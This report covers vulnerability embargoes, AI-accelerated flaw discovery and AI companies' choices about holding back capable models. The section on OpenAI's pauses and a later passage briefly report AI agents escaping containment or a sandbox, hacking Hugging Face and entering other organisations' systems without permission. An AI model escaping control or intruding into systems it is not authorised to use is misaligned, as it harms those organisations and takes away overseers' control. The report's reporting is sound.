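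Two things limited the danger from this leak. An attacker needed administrator access to the machine, as AMD stressed in a statement quoted in Culafi's *AMD processor vulnerability inadvertently leaked early*. The flaw was therefore of little use to most ordinary criminals, who could already do what they liked with such access. The people most at risk were cloud customers who pay for confidential computing, which is meant to protect their data even from the cloud company's own administrators. AMD had also shipped the fix a month before the leak, so the large cloud companies could have been well into installing it by then.

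Ormandy's role is debatable. Far more people learned of the flaw from his message than would have from a page for a single motherboard, and he worked for the company that had found it. But the page was already public, defenders had as much interest in it as attackers did, and he did not explain the flaw. He also complained that AMD had been "excruciating to deal with" and that he had not been allowed to see the patch before the leak. If AMD would not show its fix even to an experienced Google researcher, it was relying heavily on getting the fix right without outside help.

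### Hiding a fix in plain sight

Several recent embargoes have covered attacks whose fixes were already public. Linux developers tried this approach with page-table isolation in 2017, and it has worked better recently.

VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an attack of the same name, a new form of Spectre variant 2. It exploits just-in-time compilers, which write machine code while a program is running. When a compiler deletes one piece of code and puts another in the same place, the processor may still have the old piece's starting address stored. It then jumps speculatively into the middle of the new code, past any safety checks. VUSec's attack on Linux reads eight bytes per second from an Intel machine. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that this is enough to steal the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in three to five minutes.

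The Linux fix went public in early July, almost three months before the attack was published. Its developers called it hardening, as they had with KAISER, but were more open about the reason. A public notice of 25 July, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), explained the central idea of the attack, that a jump into a new program could follow a prediction left by the old one. VUSec and the news site SecurityWeek published on 29 September, according to Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026), and no earlier public attack is known.

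In 2017 a vaguer clue was enough for brainsmoke. Part of the difference is probably that the newer patch looked ordinary. It cleared the processor's predictions only when the kernel reused certain memory, so it did not slow every request to the kernel or need Linus Torvalds to make an exception to his rules. After eight years of Spectre variants, one more such patch was also less surprising. But administrators may have found it easy to ignore. The day after the attack was published, a commenter on Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026) had to point out that the danger was practical and not just a matter of theoretical hardening.

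AMD's Turin flaws followed a similar course. They belong to a group of timing flaws that AMD first published in July 2025, after a report from Microsoft led it to investigate, according to Slashdot's *AMD Warns of New Meltdown, Spectre-like Bugs Affecting CPUs*. AMD told customers in its *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) to combine new microcode with operating-system updates. It said at the time that its newest design, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to the two more serious flaws. It later found that Zen 5 was vulnerable to both, in a different way, and to a third flaw.

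*Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that microcode for all three flaws had been available to Linux users since 23 September 2026, about seven weeks before the announcement. Nobody seems to have noticed what it was for. Microcode comes as binary data, without the explanations that Linux developers attach to their patches, so it reveals much less. This advantage may shrink, since the tools that Google released in March 2025 make AMD's microcode easier to study.

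The outcome in November 2026 resembled earlier ones. Google had already protected its cloud against attacks between customers. Debian had a fix for the new flaw only in its unstable version and still listed its ordinary releases as vulnerable on 12 November. Customers running virtual machines on Google's cloud had to install a patch from their operating system's supplier, if one existed, and then stop and restart the machine.

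Some fixes stay private for much longer. According to the dates in Andrew Cooper's *x86/amd* (2026), he wrote Xen's fix for a flaw in AMD processors' opcode cache, which stores decoded instructions, on 4 November 2025. The fix added only 19 lines. The flaw became public on 12 May 2026 with Xen Project's *Xen Security Advisory 490 v1 (CVE-2025-54518)* (2026). Xen's developers had apparently held a nearly finished patch for six months, whereas OpenBSD's Theo de Raadt had objected to waiting one month. Xen's case suggests that open-source projects can keep a secret for months when a chipmaker trusts them with it, although it doesn't show that the wait was necessary.

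### When the companies disagree about the danger

Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT reported the Interrupt Injection attack to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026. Defences against Spectre variant 2 clear the processor's predictions just before the kernel relies on them. The MIT researchers timed an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor briefly stop and do something else, to fall between the clearing and the use. On one older AMD processor, that gap was only two instructions. They still read the file of password hashes in five out of ten attempts, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

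AMD engineers wrote a Linux fix dated 2 June. Intel and Arm each decided that their existing advice was sufficient. The researchers had produced wrong predictions on two Intel processors but had not built a complete attack there, though they thought one was possible. Intel paid them a bonus anyway and kept quiet until the paper came out in August, six months after the report.

Intel wasn't waiting for a fix of its own, so it had less reason than AMD to want the delay. But it also had little to gain by breaking the embargo, because announcing an attack on a rival's processors would have invited questions about the wrong predictions on its own. The case is a milder version of AMD's position in 2017 and some evidence that chipmakers now routinely keep each other's secrets.

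AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) listed processors from four generations and attributed the problem to how Linux had implemented the defence. It did not name the patch or a version of Linux that contained it, so even after publication, an administrator who wanted to check a server had to know the title of the change in the kernel's records.

Disclosure went more smoothly for two recent flaws found at ETH Zurich. Intel (2025) thanked the university for coordinating the publication of Branch Privilege Injection, and told customers to get the update from the maker of their computer. The planned date of 13 May held, even though the researchers had also offered private access to their code to the conference reviewers checking it. The embargo on VMScape, an attack by a rented virtual machine on the software that hosts it, lasted only about three months. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based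 CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* quoted Intel as expecting Linux fixes on the day of disclosure. Intel could rely on existing defences, and its engineers worked with the Linux developers to apply them, according to Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025).

### What seems to make an embargo last?

Fourteen chosen cases can't settle the question, but in these cases the number of parties mattered less than the leak model suggests. The LeftoverLocals embargo involved seven competing chipmakers and held, while the Zenbleed embargo involved one and failed. In both the ASUS and Zenbleed leaks, a company released a fix too early, and no competitor or outside researcher gave away the secret. The risk of a leak may therefore depend less on how many organisations know than on how many have a finished update that somebody could publish by mistake.

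That would also explain why both leaks came late. Zenbleed's fix appeared four days before publication and the ASUS notice 18 days before. By then AMD's partners had working patches, and their ordinary release procedures are designed to get updates out quickly. A coordinator could reduce the risk of a leak with little effort by giving partners neutral wording for their release notes. ASUS, for example, could have listed "microcode update" without attracting attention.

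Foreshadow suggests that having a single owner helps more with the work than with the secrecy. The owner need not be the company that made the faulty chip. Andy Lutomirski recalled that Microsoft coordinated everything for another flaw, which affected both Intel and AMD, and did it remarkably well once it got started. But AMD was the clear owner in both of the cases where a fix got out early, and in one of them it released the fix itself.

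The evidence on neutral coordinators comes almost entirely from LeftoverLocals. CERT/CC was useful there because nobody else had a reason to contact all seven companies. It is less clear how CERT/CC would have helped with Foreshadow, because Intel already knew its customers and the kernel developers.

Embargoes have held best when the fixes revealed little about the flaws. Binary microcode for the Turin flaws was public for weeks, and even the frank description of the Branch Target Reuse patch led to no known attack. Meltdown's fix was unusually revealing because it was large, slowed computers down and was rushed. How much a fix reveals is partly luck, since engineers can't choose how big a repair a flaw will need.

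A firm date helps if the participants can tell a minor leak from one that should end the embargo. In 2018 Intel and its partners kept to 21 May although c't had already reported that new flaws were coming, and in 2025 Google kept withholding the details of AMD's flaw for a month after announcing it. Neither disclosure had given outsiders a working attack. In January 2018, when brainsmoke had a working attack, Google abandoned the agreed date within hours.

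## Can embargoes survive AI systems that find flaws?

Embargoes of about a week on software flaws still mostly hold, but AI has probably made it much harder to keep a flaw secret for months. That is a particular problem for hardware, where fixes take longest. When many people search the same code with similar AI tools, somebody else is more likely to find the flaw. AI also makes it quicker to work out a flaw from its published fix, because a model can read every public change to a program and pick out those that look like security repairs. Researchers worked out Meltdown in both of these ways without AI, but they needed rare expertise.

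### More people are finding the same flaws

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (April 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an LLM finds, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that several independent groups using LLMs were already reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

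Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, also wrote in May that the number of duplicates sent to the kernel's security team had "exploded", with up to three reports of one flaw within two days. These are maintainers' impressions, and none of them gives an overall rate to compare with the older studies, in which the share of flaws found more than once never exceeded about 22%. The explanation is still plausible, because people who ask similar models similar questions about the same public code will tend to get similar answers.

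The table shows how much the rate of rediscovery matters. The lowest rate is close to RAND's 2017 estimate, and the others are illustrative. The last column uses the planned length of the Meltdown and Spectre embargo.

| Monthly chance that someone else finds the flaw | Nobody has after 7 days | After 90 days | After 222 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 99% | 86% | 68% |
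| 20% | 95% | 51% | 19% |
| 50% | 85% | 13% | under 1% |

Even at the highest rate, a one-week embargo is fairly safe, but a seven-month embargo will almost certainly fail. A second finder may report the flaw privately, as the Graz team did, but an attacker will tell nobody. Once an attacker has found the flaw, the embargo mainly keeps the people at risk from learning about it.

### What ended the Dirty Frag embargo?

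The best-documented embargo to end early in 2026 covered Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately on 29 and 30 April and sent fixes to a public list for developers of Linux's networking code. On 7 May he gave the details to the Linux distributors' private list under a planned five-day embargo. It lasted about four hours, because a developer known as SiCk published a working attack on one of the flaws.

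SiCk (2026) wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he hadn't known about the embargo. He built the attack from the public fix, after another developer pointed out that this fix resembled the one for Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw published a week earlier. His account doesn't mention AI.

Rice reports in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* that researchers found both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag with AI assistance. Kaufman (2026) writes in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that a second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did. So the secret was already at risk when SiCk ended it by reading a patch, much as The Register's reporters had done in 2018.

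Kaufman also tested whether AI could have spotted the fix by giving it to three commercial models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he removed the explanation that came with the code, one model classified it as definitely a security fix, another as probably one and the third as probably not. He ran each test only once, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best. But they suggest that anyone can now screen public changes cheaply, and that a bland description only partly hides what a fix is for.

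A week after Dirty Frag, another Linux embargo ended in less than four hours instead of nearly six days. Openwall, which hosts the distributors' list, gives no cause in its public log. So neither case is good evidence that AI-assisted patch analysis has already broken an embargo.

The same log shows that most embargoes still work. Distributors received 69 embargoed reports in the first half of 2026, and only these two became public days before the planned date. From January to October the median embargo lasted 6.7 days, and the list's normal maximum is 14. These figures understate how long flaws stay secret, because they count only from when the distributors hear of a flaw. Kim had told the kernel maintainers a week before the distributors heard.

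### Shorter deadlines and no embargo at all

Several open-source projects have changed their rules because of AI. On 6 May Linus Torvalds proposed treating any security flaw found with ordinary AI tools as public. Tarreau agreed "99.9%" but wanted an exception for people who had done unusual work of their own to find a flaw. Kroah-Hartman (2026) then approved wording without that exception. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers keep finding the same bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should still hold back the code that triggers the bug. For other undisclosed flaws, the kernel team will delay a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

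Other projects have kept embargoes but shortened them. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that maintainers who missed the first 30 days rarely finished in the next 60, so most of those flaws became public without a fix. CPANSec, which handles security reports for shared Perl software, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14. It decided against publishing flaws immediately because that would be unfair to volunteers who maintain their software in their spare time. Some software authors still objected to the shorter embargo, although they can ask for an extension.

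*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) says that the makers of several DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses, also seemed to share Stanley's doubts. But Openwall's log shows that the makers of two of those servers, BIND and Unbound, gave Linux distributors between one and two days' private notice of new flaws that same week. That is enough time for a distributor to prepare an update, and it leaves little time for a leak.

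### Finding flaws is outpacing fixing them

The public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck credits 442 of them, about 0.5%, to the AI company Anthropic. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to search for flaws in their software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and its public dashboard tracks what happens to the findings. The table gives the figures that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November.

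| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The reported total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic says human review is the main bottleneck, and the company has confirmed many more flaws than it has been able to report.

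VulnCheck counts even fewer fixes, 217, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a more detailed list of individual findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and concluded that it is partly correct and partly based on a misreading. For example, VulnCheck misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the figure is not evidence of rediscovery by outsiders.

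Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That is reassuring, but attacks often go unnoticed. The count also excludes flaws without a catalogue entry, so it can't show whether attackers have found the thousands still waiting for a fix.

Large companies seem to be coping better than volunteers. In an early report on Glasswing, Anthropic said that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time. Anthropic has an interest in reporting such successes, but these firms can assign paid engineers to the work, which many open-source projects can't do.

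AI can also write fixes, though not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two 2026 models to repair six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. Both models had low success rates, often blocking only some of the ways to exploit a flaw or changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a wrong fix is especially harmful during an embargo, when few people can check it.

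### Why hardware is different

No hardware embargo is known to have ended early because AI rediscovered the flaw or analyzed a fix. It is less clear how many flaws AI has found in processors themselves. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, with some fixes still pending or unavailable. But many of these concerned graphics products or the software around Intel's processors. The total doesn't show how many were flaws in a chip's design, or whether AI found them.

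Processor flaws are probably harder for outsiders to find with AI than flaws in Linux. Anyone can give a model the kernel's source code, but chipmakers keep their designs secret, so outside researchers have to experiment on real chips. AI can help write and run those experiments, so this difficulty may not last. Chipmakers can also use AI to search their own designs, and they have far more information to search than outsiders do.

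Linux fixes for processor flaws can also reveal the flaws to attackers. The public fix for Branch Target Reuse led to no known attack before the embargo ended, but coordinators can rely less on a similar outcome if attackers start screening every kernel change automatically. AI may also make binary microcode easier to interpret.

AI can't shorten the rest of the process by nearly as much. An open-source project can publish a fix the day it is ready, but a chipmaker has to test microcode on every affected generation of processors and then pass it to computer makers, who test it again in their own firmware. Customers then have to install it, often with a restart. When AMD repaired its microcode signatures, 48 of the embargo's 131 days came after it had sent the finished fix to its customers. Faster programming would not have saved any of those days. A permanent repair may require a new chip,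 which takes far longer to design and manufacture than any embargo could last.

The Linux kernel documentation sets no fixed time limit on hardware embargoes. If they had to end within a week, as embargoes on ordinary kernel bugs do, most users would learn of a processor flaw long before they could do anything about it.

Chipmakers also need outside researchers to keep reporting flaws privately. In September 2026 Intel appeared to have suspended its bug bounty programme, which had paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Its new reporting programme offered no rewards, so someone who finds a processor flaw now has less to gain by taking it to Intel. Intel gave no reason for the change (Downing 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*). It may have been receiving too many AI-generated reports, but nothing confirms this.

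### Should embargoes become shorter or longer?

Supporters of shorter embargoes argue that secrecy now protects users for less time. CPANSec argues that people need to hear about a flaw promptly, even before a fix exists, so that they can protect themselves, perhaps by switching off a feature or disconnecting a machine. Kaufman says that a long embargo creates a false sense that there is no hurry and limits who can help with the fix. He favours very short embargoes that get shorter as AI helps defenders work faster.

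Those who want more time point to the workload of the people doing the repairs. In the discussion that Coopersmith joined, the developer Sebastian Pipping objected that a 30-day deadline is hard to meet when several reports arrive at almost the same time. He also doubted that GNOME's experience applied to other projects. A shorter deadline doesn't give a volunteer more hours to work, and it may produce hurried patches like those that caused so much trouble in January 2018. But overload also weakens the argument for a longer wait. A coordinator with hundreds of private reports is more likely to release one by mistake, and keeping a report private for 90 days protects nobody if no one works on it.

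For open-source software, the argument for the shorter embargo is stronger, provided maintainers who are making progress can get an extension. GNOME's reasoning is persuasive because it concerns what people did with the extra time. For processors, a shorter deadline would help only where a company is waiting longer than the work requires. Coordinators could gain more by telling computer makers and operating-system developers sooner, so they can prepare and test in parallel, although each extra participant adds some risk of a leak.

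Coordinators could settle much of this by publishing the date of every duplicate report and recording when each fix was ready and when most users had installed it. The duplicate dates would show how soon a second finder usually reports a flaw, and whether that happens sooner when the first finder used AI. Long embargoes on software are hard to justify if second reports usually come within days and few fixes arrive after the first month. But if duplicates are rare and many fixes arrive between 30 and 90 days, GNOME has made its deadline too short.

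Hardware needs separate figures, because duplicate reports about Linux are little guide to how soon someone will rediscover a processor flaw. Chipmakers hold the most useful figures, since they know when each outside report arrived and how long the microcode spent in development, in testing and with computer makers. Evidence of attacks during past embargoes would matter even more, but Spectre-style attacks are very hard to detect.

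## Have AI companies withheld dangerous capabilities together?

As of early December 2026, no AI companies are known to have jointly withheld a dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back models or delayed training on their own. Rivals have agreed to share information about risks, and several have signed safety commitments together, but no company promises in those commitments to hold something back if the others do the same.

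A secret agreement to withhold capabilities is possible, since the public knew nothing of the Spectre embargo for seven months. But it would be harder to hide than the embargo, because outsiders could see its effect on what the companies released. The best test so far came in the spring of 2026, when one company restricted a model because of its hacking ability and a rival put a similar one on general sale within weeks.

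### GPT-2, the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

No other developer had agreed to wait. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had been building a copy of GPT-2, decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. Two recent American graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. Leahy's restraint therefore didn't keep such a model from the public. This was a mild case of the unilateralist's curse, since GPT-2 turned out to do little harm.

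### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to the organisations in Project Glasswing because the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws.

The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive security work and share what they learned, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work.

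Glasswing gave defenders a head start, as the 2017 embargo had, and many of the same companies took part. It included the Linux community from the beginning, which Intel had failed to do. One partner, Google, competes with Anthropic because it develops its own leading models. But the partners agreed only on how they would use Anthropic's model, and none is known to have promised to restrict its own models.

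The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That suggests the restriction might have kept the ability to exploit flaws at this level out of general use for about half a year, if rivals had progressed at the usual rate.

OpenAI needed much less time. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it gave vetted security professionals a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive work. This looked like a matching step, and it shows that a rival may copy a cautious release without any agreement. But later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse. By the end of the month, the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests.

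On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. By then Anthropic was restricting particular uses of the ability instead of the whole model.

The restriction had lasted about two months, which was too short for many defenders, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed in November. But withholding Fable 5 for longer would probably have helped them little, because attackers could already try to get around the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

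### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. Its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to a Reuters summary reposted in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The company moved resources to safety work (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) and slowed the release of new models (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026).

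OpenAI seems to have paused a second time in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The August pause lasted two weeks, and Slashdot treated it as finished on 11 September, though the two incidents sound alike and the reports could describe a single long pause.

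Both pauses were more like safety shutdowns than decisions to withhold a capability. OpenAI stopped because it could not contain its own systems, and it could start again once it had better security. It said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and no competitor is known to have stopped at the same time.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training uses the same kind of chips as serving customers, so pausing it could free chips for them. The safety reasons may still be true, but the pauses are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety alone.

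### Anthropic's delay in November

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." On 30 November he announced what the company would do about it.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but kept selling its existing models. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100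 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Its third step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance.

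The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay, and the company could use much of what it learned once training started. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this effect.

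The 14-day wait could do more. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. By the same method, that would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

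Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. But Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible", partly because it gives the company practice in slowing down.

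*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the six-week delay as very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors and Lifland is measuring how much it slows dangerous AI. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks, while dangerous AI may arrive a few days later. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer and harder to steal, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

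### Did any rival follow?

No other company is known to have matched Anthropic's steps by early December. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Lotz and Constantin both describe it as a set of proposals, and neither reports a new delay at OpenAI. OpenAI had already paused in September, when Anthropic had announced nothing comparable, but as far as is known, the two companies' pauses never overlapped.

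Amodei's theory is that caution could spread without an agreement through a "Race to the Top", in which one company attracts good staff by adopting a responsible practice, and this pushes competitors to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He reports that after a few recruits have done this, rivals almost always become more interested in the practice.

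Some evidence supports the theory. In September Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month several of its rivals signed an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps. But hosting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than a six-week delay. Competitors have more reason to copy a practice that helps them recruit than one that gives away part of their lead, and none is yet known to have copied a practice that gives away part of its lead.

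Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the AI industry to slow down without stopping. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as still believing that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What do companies tell each other?

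The main arrangement for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting past a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to misuse a model; and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

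The agreement makes sharing easier, but nothing the forum has announced requires a member to report any particular finding or to hold back its own models after hearing about a dangerous capability. The text of the agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it contains stricter terms.

Members have also used the forum for commercial purposes. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were exchanging information there about Chinese companies that copied their models' abilities. Sharing this information is easier than sharing news of a dangerous capability, because all three lose money when a competitor copies their models.

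In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models for bad behaviour, and both published the results. The results showed outsiders weaknesses that a company might have preferred to keep private, but the models were already on sale.

Anthropic has since publicly reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed serious testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Such reports can help competitors avoid the same mistakes.

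Sharing news of a new capability is riskier. A developer that learns a rival's model has some dangerous ability also learns that the ability is achievable, and perhaps roughly how. A similar hint was enough for the Graz team to find Meltdown in 2017. Without an agreement to hold back, the warning could lead the developer to build a second dangerous model sooner.

### What have companies agreed to together?

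AI companies came closest to publicly promising joint withholding in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

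That is a serious promise on paper, but the companies did not make it to one another. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed that threshold. One signatory may therefore stop at a capability that another considers acceptable, and the second can go ahead without breaking its promise. The commitments are also voluntary, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

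In September 2026 several leaders seemed ready to go further. Slashdot reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company could slow down alongside other laboratories, though some might not agree, and that Anthropic said it was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay.

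Many of their employees had already asked for something similar. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports that an open letter in July called for companies to be able to slow development when necessary. OpenAI replied that the world might at some point need to slow development.

On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a much weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

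The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Neither report describes any signatory promising to delay or withhold a model. The regular meetings could still matter, because the companies in the Spectre and Meltdown embargo began to cooperate properly only after they met in person in November 2017.

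| Agreement | Companies | What they agreed to do | Must one hold back if the others do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | Set risk thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them | No; each company applies its own threshold |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | No known duty |
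| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Monitor and audit their models, and meet regularly | No known duty |

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to joint withholding. The companies would agree on limits to what their models can do, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before exceeding a limit. But OpenAI did not say what the first limit would be, and Constantin points out that it also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

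Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to the industry at all. He observes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader may want everyone to slow down to stay ahead. That motive would explain a call for a joint slowdown, but not why Anthropic later delayed its own training without the others.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

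Several companies have written safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. Some frameworks let the company relax those safeguards if a competitor trains or releases a model without similar ones.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest such clause. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

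Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It said that Google might not adopt the measures unless other organisations adopted similar ones, because society would be protected only if all of them did.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. By late 2024 the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the firm commitment to pause and said it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were speeding ahead. The delay in November therefore went beyond what the policy clearly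 required.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, a company that withholds it protects few people and loses customers. The firms in the Spectre embargo reasoned similarly when they published early.

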